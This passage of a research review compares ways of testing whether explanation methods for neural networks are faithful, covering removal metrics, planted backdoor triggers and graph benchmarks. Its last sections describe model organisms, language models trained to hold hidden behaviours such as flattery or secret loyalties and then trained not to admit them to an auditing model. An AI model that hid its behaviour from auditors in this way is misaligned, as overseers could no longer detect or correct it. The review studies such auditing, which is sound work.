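One such bias concerns smoothness. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, first compared two kinds of random removal, neither of which uses the model. One removed scattered pixels and the other removed a single rectangle of the same total area. These are the accuracies of retrained networks on photographs of 200 bird species:

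| Share removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

ROAR counts lower accuracy as a sign of a better explanation, so a random rectangle scores far above random pixels. This is probably because scattered gaps leave neighbouring pixels that show what is missing. It may also explain why two methods scored best on ROAR. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread over the image.

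Song and colleagues then blurred the explanations of real methods without using the model or the image. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, this blurring cannot add information about the model. Yet one kind of blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another in 74. For ROAD the counts were 78 and 76, so hiding the mask did not remove the preference for blurred explanations. Across unblurred methods, a measure of smoothness accounted for 82 to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* had reported a hint of this in 2021, when its attribution maps, once smoothed, matched two methods that had been slightly ahead on ROAR.

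Blurring an explanation cannot add information, but it can make existing information easier to use. If the explanation contains random errors, averaging the importance scores of neighbouring pixels may move the truly important pixels to the top, and the explanation would then deserve a better benchmark score. This reasoning does not justify a better score for the random rectangle, which has no information about pixel importance to recover.

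Song and colleagues also prove that an explanation can get a better ROAR score while containing no information about the model. In their example, there are two features, and the label equals the first. One explanation identifies whichever feature the model relies on, and a processed version always identifies the first. The processed version is the same for every model, but it scores better because it always identifies the feature that determines the label in the data, and removing that feature removes the information about the label.

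### Training the model on incomplete inputs

Another remedy is to train the model that people will use on inputs with parts missing. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) proposed this for text in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, after rejecting the usual argument for retraining. They point out that when a single trained model's output drops, the cause is not in doubt, because someone replaced the words and this is how that model responds to the change. A model that was familiar with such inputs would be a different model.

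Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but on unfamiliar inputs the output also depends on the random numbers that initialised the network and on its designers' choices. They imagine a model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To test an explanation, the evaluator replaces the word with a blank marker that never appeared in the training data. The score then depends on the model's output for the marker, which the training data did not determine. Training the same model again from another random start could change the score even if both versions had learned the same thing about every word.

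Their remedy adds a second copy of each training example with most of its words removed at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets, but raised accuracy on text with missing words by up to 22.9 points.

Hase and colleagues compared explanation methods on both kinds of model, allowing each method typically 1,000 runs of the model per explanation. Anchors looks for words that are enough to keep the prediction the same. Random search tries random selections of words and keeps the one with the best score. Parallel local search, their own method, starts from ten random selections and improves each by small changes. The table gives sufficiency (low is good) on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, and comprehensiveness (high is good) on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, in percentage points:

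| Method | SNLI, ordinary model | SNLI, trained with gaps | BoolQ, ordinary model | BoolQ, trained with gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 | 16.8 | 12.2 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 | 29.9 | 15.5 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 52.0 | 36.3 |
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 | 55.8 | 31.6 |
| Parallel local search | **−1.7** | **14.2** | **72.8** | **47.8** |

The top-ranked method was the same with both models, but the order below it changed. Anchors beat LIME on SNLI only with the ordinary model. On BoolQ, random search beat LIME with the ordinary model and trailed it with the other, although the margins of error overlap.

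These numbers support the fourth step of the argument. The search methods optimise the metric directly, so they should gain most if removing words can confuse the model. Hase and colleagues say that it is easier to find words that push the model's confidence to 0 or 1 on ordinary models. Across five datasets and two metrics, local search's lead over LIME shrank in seven of ten comparisons when the models had been trained on inputs with words removed, and in one of these LIME overtook it. The evidence is imperfect because the two columns describe different models and the lead grew in the other three comparisons.

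Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended this approach to any number of missing words. They masked between 0 and 100% of the words in half of each training batch and left the other half intact. They also used a statistical test to check whether the model's internal activity on masked test inputs resembled its activity on familiar inputs. They repeated the test after masking the words selected in each explanation, because this differs from masking words at random. Models trained in the usual way often failed the test, and they were less accurate on fully masked text than always guessing the most common class.

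Methods that work by masking words did best. On film reviews, the area between the accuracy curves for random masking and for each explanation was 56.4 for beam search, 51.6 for leave-one-out, 31.8 for integrated gradients and 12.2 for the gradient. Part of this lead comes from identifying words that count against the prediction, since leave-one-out scored only 16.6 when it ignored the sign of each word's effect. The masking methods also remove words the same way the metric does, so the correction for strange inputs does not fix the older problem of overlap between method and metric. Madsen and colleagues did not score explanations on ordinary models, where they consider the metric invalid, so it is unclear whether the training changed the ranking.

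### Checking the corrections against a known order

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with a random share of their features removed. It then tests the copy by removing a random part of the features that the explanation marks as important, but never more than were removed in training. Because the removals in training don't depend on any explanation, training cannot leak information from one, as it can in ROAR.

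To check the metric, they added increasing amounts of noise to an explanation and looked at whether the metric ranked the noisier versions lower. They did this for SmoothGrad-Squared and for Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heat map from a late layer of the network. Robust Fidelity, an earlier metric, also removes a random part of the marked features but does not fine-tune the model. In the table, 1 is the correct order and −1 is exactly backwards, for tests that remove important pixels from two sets of small photographs:

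| Metric | CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | 0.68 | −0.81 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 | 0.83 | −0.63 |
| Robust Fidelity | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM maps on CIFAR-100 in almost exactly the reverse of the correct order, giving noisier maps better scores. A preference for smooth maps would have had the opposite effect. Class information in the mask is a more likely explanation, since noise would scramble it.

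The correction was not always needed. All four metrics gave the correct order on these photographs when the test kept the important pixels and removed the rest, and on film reviews plain removal did as well as F-Fidelity. The experiment also compares each explanation only with damaged copies of itself, so it shows that F-Fidelity can detect damage, but not that it would rank two different methods correctly.

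### The 2026 proposal to make training a condition

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs, August 2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it meets two conditions. "Agreement" requires that its scores predict the effect of changing the model's input or internal state, within a stated tolerance. "Validity" requires that the model has trained on changes of that kind. By this definition, a deletion score for an ordinary model, which has not trained on deletions, cannot establish with certainty whether an explanation is faithful, however carefully the evaluator chooses the replacement value.

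Steerling-8B is a language model built to meet the second condition. During training, it restores masked words in texts where anywhere from none to all of the words are masked, so it learns that the mask marker means "no information here". Its average benchmark performance was within roughly 10% of that of similarly sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

Requiring models to be trained on incomplete text answers Hase and colleagues' objection, because their output on such text then comes from training. The requirement is hard to apply to existing models, because retraining one produces a different model. It also doesn't settle which explanation method is better, since comprehensiveness and sufficiency can still rank methods differently on a model that has seen every kind of gap. If a model was trained on random gaps, the gaps chosen by an explanation may still be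 unusual for it. Unfamiliar inputs are also not the only source of error. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) found that four metrics failed to identify correct explanations of decision trees even on images with black backgrounds, where blacked-out pixels look less out of place.

### Corrected metrics for graphs

Researchers have had the same debate about graph neural networks, whose inputs are nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. The network repeatedly updates each node using information from its neighbours, and an explanation marks the edges that mattered most. The usual metrics, fidelity-plus and fidelity-minus, are comprehensiveness and sufficiency applied to edges.

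The corrections for graphs resemble those for images. GInX-Eval (2023) retrains the network on altered graphs, and Robust Fidelity began as a metric for graphs. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) reports that briefly adapting the classifier to altered graphs reduced a drop in fidelity scores, which suggests that the drop came from inputs unlike the training data. The paper still relies mainly on agreement with human annotations, which measures plausibility.

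Plain removal also remains in use, as in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026). The paper warns that altered graphs may distort its scores and presents the scores as comparisons under a shared procedure, but a shared procedure can still favour one method.

The meaning of removal is unclear for graphs. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) distinguishes deleting an edge from silencing the message it carries. Suppose a node averages the messages of three neighbours. Deleting two of the edges raises the weight of the third message from 1/3 to 1, while silencing those two messages and keeping the edges leaves it at 1/3.

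They built two versions of integrated gradients, one for each kind of removal, and scored both versions under both kinds. On networks that simply add up the messages, the two kinds of removal are equivalent, and the scores agreed to within rounding error. On other networks, each version scored higher than the other under its own kind of removal in nine of 11 combinations of dataset and network. With GNNExplainer, a method that learns which edges to keep, the same happened in only four of 11, and repeated runs on one graph often gave quite different rankings.

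Di Mauro and colleagues advise running both tests unless the question being asked calls for only one, and they do not call either kind of removal correct. For example, a chemist may want to know what happens without a bond, while an engineer may want to know what one message contributes. Both tests still have the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because deleting bonds can produce chemically implausible molecules and silencing messages can put the network into internal states that never arose in training.

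## Benchmarks with a known or assumed right answer

An evaluator who has the right answer can compare each explanation with it directly, instead of inferring quality from the effects of removing features. These answers come from three sources, and each source requires its own assumption to support conclusions about fidelity.

| Source of the answer | What the evaluator must assume | How the assumption can fail |
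|---|---|---|
| People marked what matters | The model relies on what people rely on | A classifier identifies pictures by their backgrounds |
| A designer made certain features predictive | A model that solves the task uses those features and no others | Another pattern predicts the label equally well |
| The model's workings are fully known | One rule for turning those workings into importance scores is correct | Two reasonable rules give different scores |

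Model organisms extend the idea to language models, and artificial data extend it to sparse autoencoders.

### Answers marked by people

Human answers are usually boxes or outlines around objects, or highlighted words in texts. These may not match what the model uses. A model may recognise a car by the road beneath it, which an outline of the car leaves out. Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, add that an animal classifier may rely more on the face than on the tail.

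In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) pasted geometric shapes and dinosaurs onto textured backgrounds and trained image classifiers on the results. In one version, every object appeared equally often on every background. In the other, certain objects usually appeared on certain backgrounds. Three attribution methods placed about 95% of the importance inside the object's outline when the backgrounds were balanced, but only about 50% when they were not. Lee and colleagues conclude that the network in the unbalanced version had learned to use the background. That network was also more accurate (93% against 86%), so its reliance on the background could not be detected from accuracy alone.

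A benchmark that used the object's outline as the right answer would give these explanations lower scores, while a tool that traced the object without using the network would score close to 100% in both versions. For a second type of network, a vision transformer, only about 70% of the importance fell on the object even with balanced backgrounds. Lee and colleagues suggest that this network makes more use of distant parts of the image, but inaccurate explanations would produce the same figure.

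When people judge explanations directly, they also bring expectations about what the model should have used. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes a survey in which 148 people chose the best of up to six highlighted versions of an animal photograph, without knowing which method had produced each one, and said which parts of the animal they considered important for recognising it. The method ProtoPNet won with 1,045 points, ahead of ACE with 763 and RISE with 643. The choices correlated strongly with the expectations in several cases, such as stripes for ProtoPNet on tigers and zebras, and the trunk for ACE on elephants. The network may well use stripes and trunks, but the survey could not test whether it does.

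Plausibility and fidelity can also change separately in text models. *Explanation Bias is a Product* cites one study in which more training data usually made explanations agree better with human highlights without making them more faithful. It cites another in which the explanations of larger models were more faithful but no more plausible. The second finding depends on the fidelity metric, since comprehensiveness gave a different result from the others.

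### Answers built into the data

Artificial data avoid the need for human judgement. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, hid tetrominoes, the four-block shapes of the game Tetris, in noisy images of 64 by 64 pixels. Networks had to solve one of four tasks:

- **Linear:** a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to the background.
- **Multiplicative:** the same shapes in the same places, but multiplied into the background.
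- **Moved and rotated:** a T or an L anywhere in the image, turned by any multiple of 90 degrees.
- **XOR:** both shapes in every image, each either added or subtracted, with the class depending on whether the two signs match.

Each task used three types of background (plain noise, smoothed noise and ImageNet photographs). The right answer was the set of pixels covered by the shapes. In the first two tasks it included both positions, because the absence of one shape is as informative as the presence of the other. Clark and colleagues tested sixteen explanation methods on networks with at least 80% accuracy. They also tested four baselines that do not use the network: two edge detectors, random scores and the image itself.

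Clark and colleagues found that popular explanation methods often did not do significantly better than random scores or edge detection. With smoothed noise, the Laplace filter, a simple edge detector, beat nearly all of them on the moved-and-rotated and XOR tasks, although the networks were at least 99.5% accurate on those tasks. This is probably because they smoothed the background much more than the shapes, which left the shapes with the sharpest edges in the image.

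They attribute the methods' poor results on smoothed noise to **suppressor variables**, features that are unrelated to the answer by themselves but help a model cancel noise in other features, like $x_3$ in the three-feature example used against ROAR. For example, a model can use a part of a photograph that shows only the lighting to correct an object's brightness, even though that part doesn't indicate which object is present. Smoothing creates suppressors because it makes neighbouring pixels share noise, so a model can use a pixel just outside a shape to estimate the noise inside it.

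A two-feature version of that example shows what suppressors do to the scores. Let $z$ be the signal and $n$ independent noise that is usually much larger, and let

$$x_1=z+n,\qquad x_2=n,\qquad f=x_1-x_2=z$$

The task is to tell whether $z$ is positive, and the model is always right. Clark and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label or the designer linked it to the label. Under this definition, the right answer is $x_1$ alone. Setting $x_2$ to zero changes the output by $n$, and setting $x_1$ to zero changes it by $z+n$. Each change is larger than the other in about half of all cases. Occlusion measures both changes exactly, but its top-ranked feature matches the right answer only about half the time, which is chance level.

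A poor score on smoothed backgrounds can therefore mean that a method is inaccurate, or that it accurately reports the use of a suppressor. Altering the background pixels and recording the network's response would help distinguish the two. Clark and colleagues defend their definition by arguing that users often expect highlighted features to be related to the outcome, and that a doctor who believed this about a suppressor would draw a false medical conclusion. That is a good reason to want such a benchmark, but the benchmark then measures whether explanations are accurate about the data rather than about the network. Its scores on plain noise come closer to measuring fidelity, because that noise creates no suppressors. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that even there, a network may use only part of a shape.

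A benchmark can also use random labels, so that nothing in the input predicts them. *Explanation Bias is a Product* trained two language models this way on sequences of 20 items, such as random full stops and commas, and treats any consistent preference for an item or position in the explanations as bias. On one of the models, the gradient mostly chose items near the start, while integrated gradients favoured full stops over commas. But a model trained on random labels may still base its output on the start of the text, in which case an explanation that marks the start is correct. The methods also disagreed about the same model, which is stronger evidence of bias because it suggests that some of the preferences came from the methods.

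### Graph networks that ignore the planted pattern

Benchmarks for graph networks usually rely on planted answers. In the standard procedure, which Tortorella (2025) describes, researchers train a network to high accuracy on graphs with a known pattern, then check whether explanations identify the pattern. One common pattern is a five-node "house", a square with a roof.

Faber and colleagues (2021) objected to this practice in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarizes their argument. If one class of graphs contains pattern A and the other contains pattern B, a network can detect only B and output "A" by default, through the constants it adds to its outputs. An accurate explanation would then not highlight pattern A. A trivial rule, such as marking a node's nearest neighbours, may also recover the planted pattern, and a poorly trained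 network may not have learned the pattern at all. Faber and colleagues built three datasets meant to avoid these problems.

*XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks* (Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda, 2024) reports what looks like the first problem in networks that had perfect accuracy. In one of its datasets, only graphs of one class contain a planted grid of nine nodes. The grid also raises the average number of connections per node, which was at most 1.93 without the grid and at least 2.20 with it. A network can therefore solve the task by checking whether the average exceeds 2, without recognising the grid.

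Fontanesi and colleagues trained three types of network and explained each with CAM, which scores a node by its contribution to the final output. They then compared the explanations with two possible right answers, the nodes of the grid and the nodes with more than three connections. A score of 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 is chance:

| Network | Match with the grid | Match with highly connected nodes |
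|---|---|---|
| GC | **1.000** | 0.731 |
| GIN | **0.954** | 0.822 |
| GESN | 0.806 | **1.000** |

The second column suggests that CAM works perfectly on GESN and that GESN uses a different rule. From the first column alone, one would conclude that CAM works less well on GESN. The same ambiguity affected three of the four datasets. However, Fontanesi and colleagues inferred the network's rule from the explanations they were testing, which weakens the evidence. They also note that integrated gradients tends to highlight well-connected nodes anyway when the nodes carry no information of their own. One could test the inference independently by adding connections outside the grid and checking whether GESN changed its answer.

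Other papers have tried to fix these benchmarks. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) notes that even randomly chosen nodes or edges can recover some planted answers, and it introduces a generator of artificial graphs designed to avoid Faber and colleagues' objections. *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025) replaces artificial graphs with real molecules, arguing that artificial datasets have no direct link to faithfulness. Real molecules are more relevant to chemists, but a network may still classify them by something other than the marked atoms.

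### A backdoor as the right answer

Changing the model as well as the data gives better grounds for assuming which parts of the input the model uses. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) do this in BackX, a benchmark presented in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. They add a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images, give those images a false label, and retrain the network. The network then classifies ordinary images correctly but assigns the false label to images that contain the trigger.

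To test a method, they use it to explain the false prediction, then replace the highest-ranked pixels with the corresponding pixels from the original image, before the trigger was added. If the highest-ranked pixels cover the trigger, the prediction should return to the correct class. Using real pixels from the original image avoids much of the trouble that grey patches and blur cause. A separate metric, trigger recall, measures the share of the trigger's pixels that are among the highest-ranked ones.

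Yang and colleagues set out four criteria for a trustworthy benchmark:

- The model being explained stays the same throughout the test. ROAR breaks this by retraining.
- The inputs stay like the training data. Deletion and insertion break this by removing pixels.
- The benchmark supplies a right answer that evaluators can check. They consider the pointing game only partly adequate, because human annotations are an incomplete guide to what the model uses.
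- The metric responds to small changes in an explanation. They fault several known-answer benchmarks that only compare the marked region with the most highly scored one.

Yang and colleagues give their own benchmark, BackX, 3.5 points out of 4 and the other benchmarks between 2 and 3. Their objections to the other benchmarks are reasonable, but the totals are weak evidence that BackX is better, because they also wrote the scoring criteria.

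BackX still relies on the assumption that the network uses the whole trigger. When the trigger succeeds in nearly every image, that shows only that it is enough to cause the false prediction. If the network responds only to one corner of the trigger, an accurate explanation will mark that corner and get a low trigger recall. The test that restores pixels is less vulnerable, because restoring the corner would bring back the correct class.

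Yang and colleagues also limited the comparison to nine methods. They left out LIME, SHAP and occlusion, which they consider unreliable and slow, and LRP and DeepLIFT, which break certain mathematical rules. They used BackX itself to choose settings for each family of methods, such as whether to ignore the signs of the scores. This gave gradient methods a favourable setting, but it means that the final scores do not come from an independent test. Gradient methods did best on CIFAR-10 and methods related to integrated gradients did best on traffic signs, so the ranking differed between datasets even with a planted trigger.

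### Models built by hand

Many different models can fit the same data equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Lee and colleagues infer that evaluators can fully trust the right answers for artificial data only if they also build the model by hand. XAI-Units therefore pairs small artificial datasets with networks whose weights follow from a formula. Each pair tests one kind of behaviour, as software engineers test one function at a time.

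Knowing every weight still does not settle how much importance each input should get. Brandt and colleagues also built an image classifier by hand, out of detectors joined by AND and OR, and say that deriving the answers from the model ensures the absence of bias. But they needed a rule for dividing the credit. Their rule gives full credit to both inputs of an AND and splits the credit between the active inputs of an OR. For two active inputs, with zero as the replacement value, the common definitions compare as follows:

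| Model | Brandt and colleagues' rule | Occlusion | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| A or B | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Occlusion agrees with the rule on AND, and the Shapley value agrees with it on OR, but neither method misdescribes the model. Brandt and colleagues also multiply weights by pixel values to get their final answer for parts of the image that support the class, a calculation that resembles gradient times input. They concede that their answers may conflict with what a method was designed to highlight.

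XAI-Units has a similar dependence. Lee and colleagues derived its answers by setting inputs to a reference value, mostly zero. Of the seven methods they compared, integrated gradients had the most perfect results on the hand-built networks, with zero error in six of eight tests. It had no perfect results on networks of the ordinary kind that they trained on the same data. This table compares it with a method that estimates Shapley values by sampling (lower is better):

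| Behaviour tested | Integrated gradients, hand-built | Shapley, hand-built | Integrated gradients, trained | Shapley, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | **0.000** | **0.000** | 0.003 | **0.001** |
| Conflicting features | 0.175 | **0.055** | **0.060** | 0.068 |
| Interacting features | **0.000** | 0.073 | 0.084 | **0.074** |
| Meaningful zeros | **0.000** | **0.000** | 0.345 | **0.218** |
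| AND | **0.000** | 0.010 | **0.044** | 0.045 |
| OR | **0.000** | 0.010 | **0.034** | **0.034** |

Most differences in the last two columns are small compared with the variation between repeated runs, so there is no clear winner on the trained networks. The errors for these networks also include cases where the network had not learned the intended behaviour exactly.

The two definitions differ on the test for interacting features. Suppose a client's credit score is salary times a weight, which is 1 for young clients and 3 for old ones (invented numbers). An old client with a salary of 2 gets a score of 6. Gradient times input had zero error on this kind of test, so the right answer must credit salary with its current weight times its value, which is 6. The Shapley value, with "young" as the reference, credits salary with 4 and age with 2. The test counts the credit to age as an error, even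 though being old tripled the client's score.

The way a network is built can also affect how well an explanation method scores. In the conflict test, two features cancel each other, and the hand-built network cancels them in a way that reduces its internal gradients to zero, so gradient-based methods miss both features. Lee and colleagues suspect that the trained networks spread the cancellation over many neurons, which left some gradients for these methods to use. An evaluator who tested only the hand-built network would rate integrated gradients poorly on conflicts, partly because of how that network was wired.

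XAI-Units also includes a small language model that gives a fixed response whenever a trigger word appears. Occlusion assigned all of the importance to the trigger word, compared with 67% for the Shapley method, 37% for LIME and 4% for integrated gradients. This task suits occlusion especially well because a single word decides the output. In a version of the model that responded to the trigger less reliably, no method assigned more than 8% of the importance to the trigger word.

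Lee and colleagues accept that success on hand-built networks does not guarantee success on real ones, and do not offer a definitive ranking. Their tests are more useful for finding faults. DeepLIFT, a method that compares a network's activity with its activity on a reference input, should have had almost no error in one test, but its error was 62.9 because a popular software library differed from the method's original design. With the correct calculation, the error was zero.

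### Testing the metrics themselves

An explanation known to be correct can also be used to test a metric, because a sound metric should give it a good score. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used decision trees, which reach each prediction through a series of yes-or-no tests on single pixels. They trained two trees, each on 50,000 images of circles, squares and crosses, to predict a number calculated from how many of each shape were present. One tree's images had black backgrounds and the other's had textured ones. The explanation marked every pixel the tree had tested on its way to the prediction, weighted by how much that test had helped sort the training data.

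They treated these explanations as perfect and applied four metrics to 2,000 more images from each set. Faithfulness Correlation correlates importance scores with changes in the output for groups of pixels, and Faithfulness Estimate does the same for single regions. Region Perturbation, a deletion-type metric, measures the average fall in output.

| Metric | Expected score | Black backgrounds | Textured backgrounds |
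|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region Perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 6.0 | 86 million |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that the metrics are not reliable enough for real use. They attribute the worse results on textured backgrounds to unfamiliar inputs. (They say that all four metrics got worse, but Region Perturbation improved slightly.)

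These results may not carry over to neural networks. The trees' explanations consisted of a few scattered pixels, while image networks usually respond to compact local patterns. Trees also change their output in jumps, when a pixel crosses a threshold. Metrics that alter whole regions could therefore perform much better or worse on a network.

A more basic problem is that the explanations count as perfect only under the rule that produced them. Suppose a tree first tests pixel A, which helped a great deal in sorting the training data, and then pixel B, which helped a little. For one image, changing A sends the tree down another branch that ends in the same prediction, while changing B lowers the prediction by 0.5. The explanation ranks A first, but only B affects the output. A metric that correlates scores with effects would correctly rate this explanation as bad.

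The expected scores are also doubtful. Region Perturbation depends on how far the output can fall, so a perfect explanation need not score 1. On the review "Funny and moving", the best possible ranking had a comprehensiveness of only 0.25. Infidelity has no upper limit and requires scores in the same units as the output, but measures of sorting are not in those units. The experiment is good evidence that these numbers do not measure fidelity on an absolute scale, but weaker evidence about whether the metrics can distinguish a better explanation from a worse one. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues themselves report that Pixel Flipping, which they consider similar to Region Perturbation, ranked first in an earlier test of ten metrics.

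Comparing good explanations with bad ones requires no absolute scale. *GInX-Eval* includes three artificial explanations of each graph: the planted answer, random scores, and the planted answer with important and unimportant edges swapped. A sound metric should rank them in that order, from best to worst. The damage tests by Zheng and colleagues (2024) and by Selbæk and Hammer (2026) follow the same principle but start from an existing method's explanation instead of a planted one.

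*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) scored explanations by whether the marked part of a graph was necessary and sufficient for the prediction. On three datasets with planted answers, ranking methods by this score correlated strongly with ranking them by agreement with the answers. This suggests that removal metrics can sometimes replace a known answer, although the paper also introduces an explanation method that optimises the same two properties. If the networks had not used the planted patterns, however, the metric should have disagreed with the planted answers, and a strong correlation would count against it.

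## Language models trained to have a known hidden behaviour

Model organisms, which are language models trained to have a known hidden behaviour, give evaluators a known answer to check explanations against, as planted backdoor triggers do for image classifiers. But the training that plants a behaviour may make it easier or harder to find than one that arose by itself, in which case the scores would be weak evidence of how well an explanation method works on ordinary models.

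### Planting a behaviour and scoring its discovery

Researchers usually start from a finished chat model and give it a short extra round of training on one of these:

- **Transcripts** of conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour. The model learns to produce the assistant's replies.
- **Synthetic documents**, such as invented news articles or test reports, that describe the behaviour or treat a false fact as true. The model sees no demonstrations.
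- **Preference pairs**, which give two replies to the same prompt, one with the behaviour and one without. Training makes the reply with the behaviour more likely relative to the other. The usual algorithm is direct preference optimisation (DPO).

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built the most complete benchmark of this kind, *AuditBench*. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties. For each behaviour, they trained some models on 3,000 transcripts that showed it and 3,000 ordinary conversations, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown it.

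Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked, which a model good at hiding it would not do. The researchers therefore trained them further on prompts that had drawn admissions. The milder version used replies with the admission edited out, and the stronger version also used the original admissions as examples of what to avoid. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training against admission gives 56 models.

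The investigator is another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It chats with the target, with or without an extra tool, and then lists ten guesses. A judge model counts the attempt as a success if any guess matches the planted behaviour. Every investigator gets ten guesses, so the comparison with a chat-only investigator is fair even though some guesses may be right by luck. The investigator makes 16 attempts for each combination of tool and model.

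| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | **58.0%** |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the reply begins, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text outside the chat format. The helper writes many varied prompts for it. Honesty steering alters the target's internal activity by adding a pattern associated with honest answers. Of the five tools that read or alter internal activity, including honesty steering, none matched the best prompting tools.

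The results depended heavily on how the behaviour had been planted. On document-trained models with the milder training against admission, the five internal tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On transcript-trained models they made almost no difference. The tools could therefore look useful or useless depending on which of these groups a benchmark included. Text completion with a helper reached 86.6% on the document-trained group, perhaps because continuing raw text resembles the way those models learned the behaviour.

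Two features of the design could also affect which tool scores best. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 of the models, covering six behaviours. The published results appear to include these models, since the counts for one of the six behaviours, deferring to users, cover all four of its models. Including them could favour tools that had more settings to tune. The scores also depend on the skill of the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a low score may reflect the investigator's limits rather than the tool's. Some tools produced informative output when tested alone but did not help the investigator, which used them too little, could not tell useful evidence from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a guess.

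### Traces of narrow training

The examples in a planted data set tend to share a subject. A model can reduce its training error by favouring that subject even where it is irrelevant. A tool could then find the subject without detecting anything about how the behaviour works.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested for this with text that had nothing to do with the planted behaviour. They ran 10,000 passages through the model before and after the extra training and averaged the difference in internal activity:

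$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[h^{\text{after}}_j(x_i)-h^{\text{before}}_j(x_i)\big]$$

Here $x_i$ is a passage, $n$ is the number of passages, and $h_j$ is the activity in the model's middle layer at token $j$, one of the first five tokens (words or pieces of words). If training had changed the model only where the behaviour was relevant, this average should contain little information about the behaviour.

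The average difference carried a lot of information. The researchers translated it into the words it most resembled, and also added it to the model's activity while the model was writing. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. Its difference translated into words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers added the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model produced a "cozy cat coffee". A model trained on false facts about baking, with its own difference added, answered the same request with baking instructions.

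The study covered 33 organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Twenty had learned false facts from documents. The rest included models trained on bad medical or financial advice and models trained to keep a word secret. An investigator that saw the translated words and altered texts did more than twice as well as investigators that could only chat at naming the general subject of the training. It did over 30 times better on specific details, so the chat-only investigators must have found almost none of them.

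Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes the shift in the model's activity. When they removed the shift, the model got worse on its training data and better on unrelated text, as would be expected if the shift helped only on narrow data. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace, though in some cases the model learned the planted behaviour less well. They could not rule out other artefacts.

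This is good evidence that a tool can succeed on these model organisms by finding a by-product of the training. The by-product inflates scores if people read them as estimates of success on ordinary models. It also favours tools that subtract the original model's activity, since it is a difference between the two models. AuditBench's internal tools examine only the trained model, which may be why they gained so little from document training compared with the 30-fold advantage here.

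### One behaviour, seven ways of training it

To measure how much the training method matters, researchers have to plant the same behaviour by several methods and keep its strength constant. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) did this with 61 model organisms in *The Model Organism Lottery*. The harmless behaviours they planted were believing eight false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. The base models were OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about 1 billion parameters.

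Six of the seven methods further trained a finished model on transcripts, documents or preference pairs, either alone or with an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated training, added the behaviour to the preference data from the model's original training. For OLMo, this meant changing or adding less than 2.5% of roughly 378,000 pairs and rerunning that stage. Integrated training is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might enter a real model. The total of 61 includes repeat runs with reshuffled data and a second set of submarine models trained on newly generated data.

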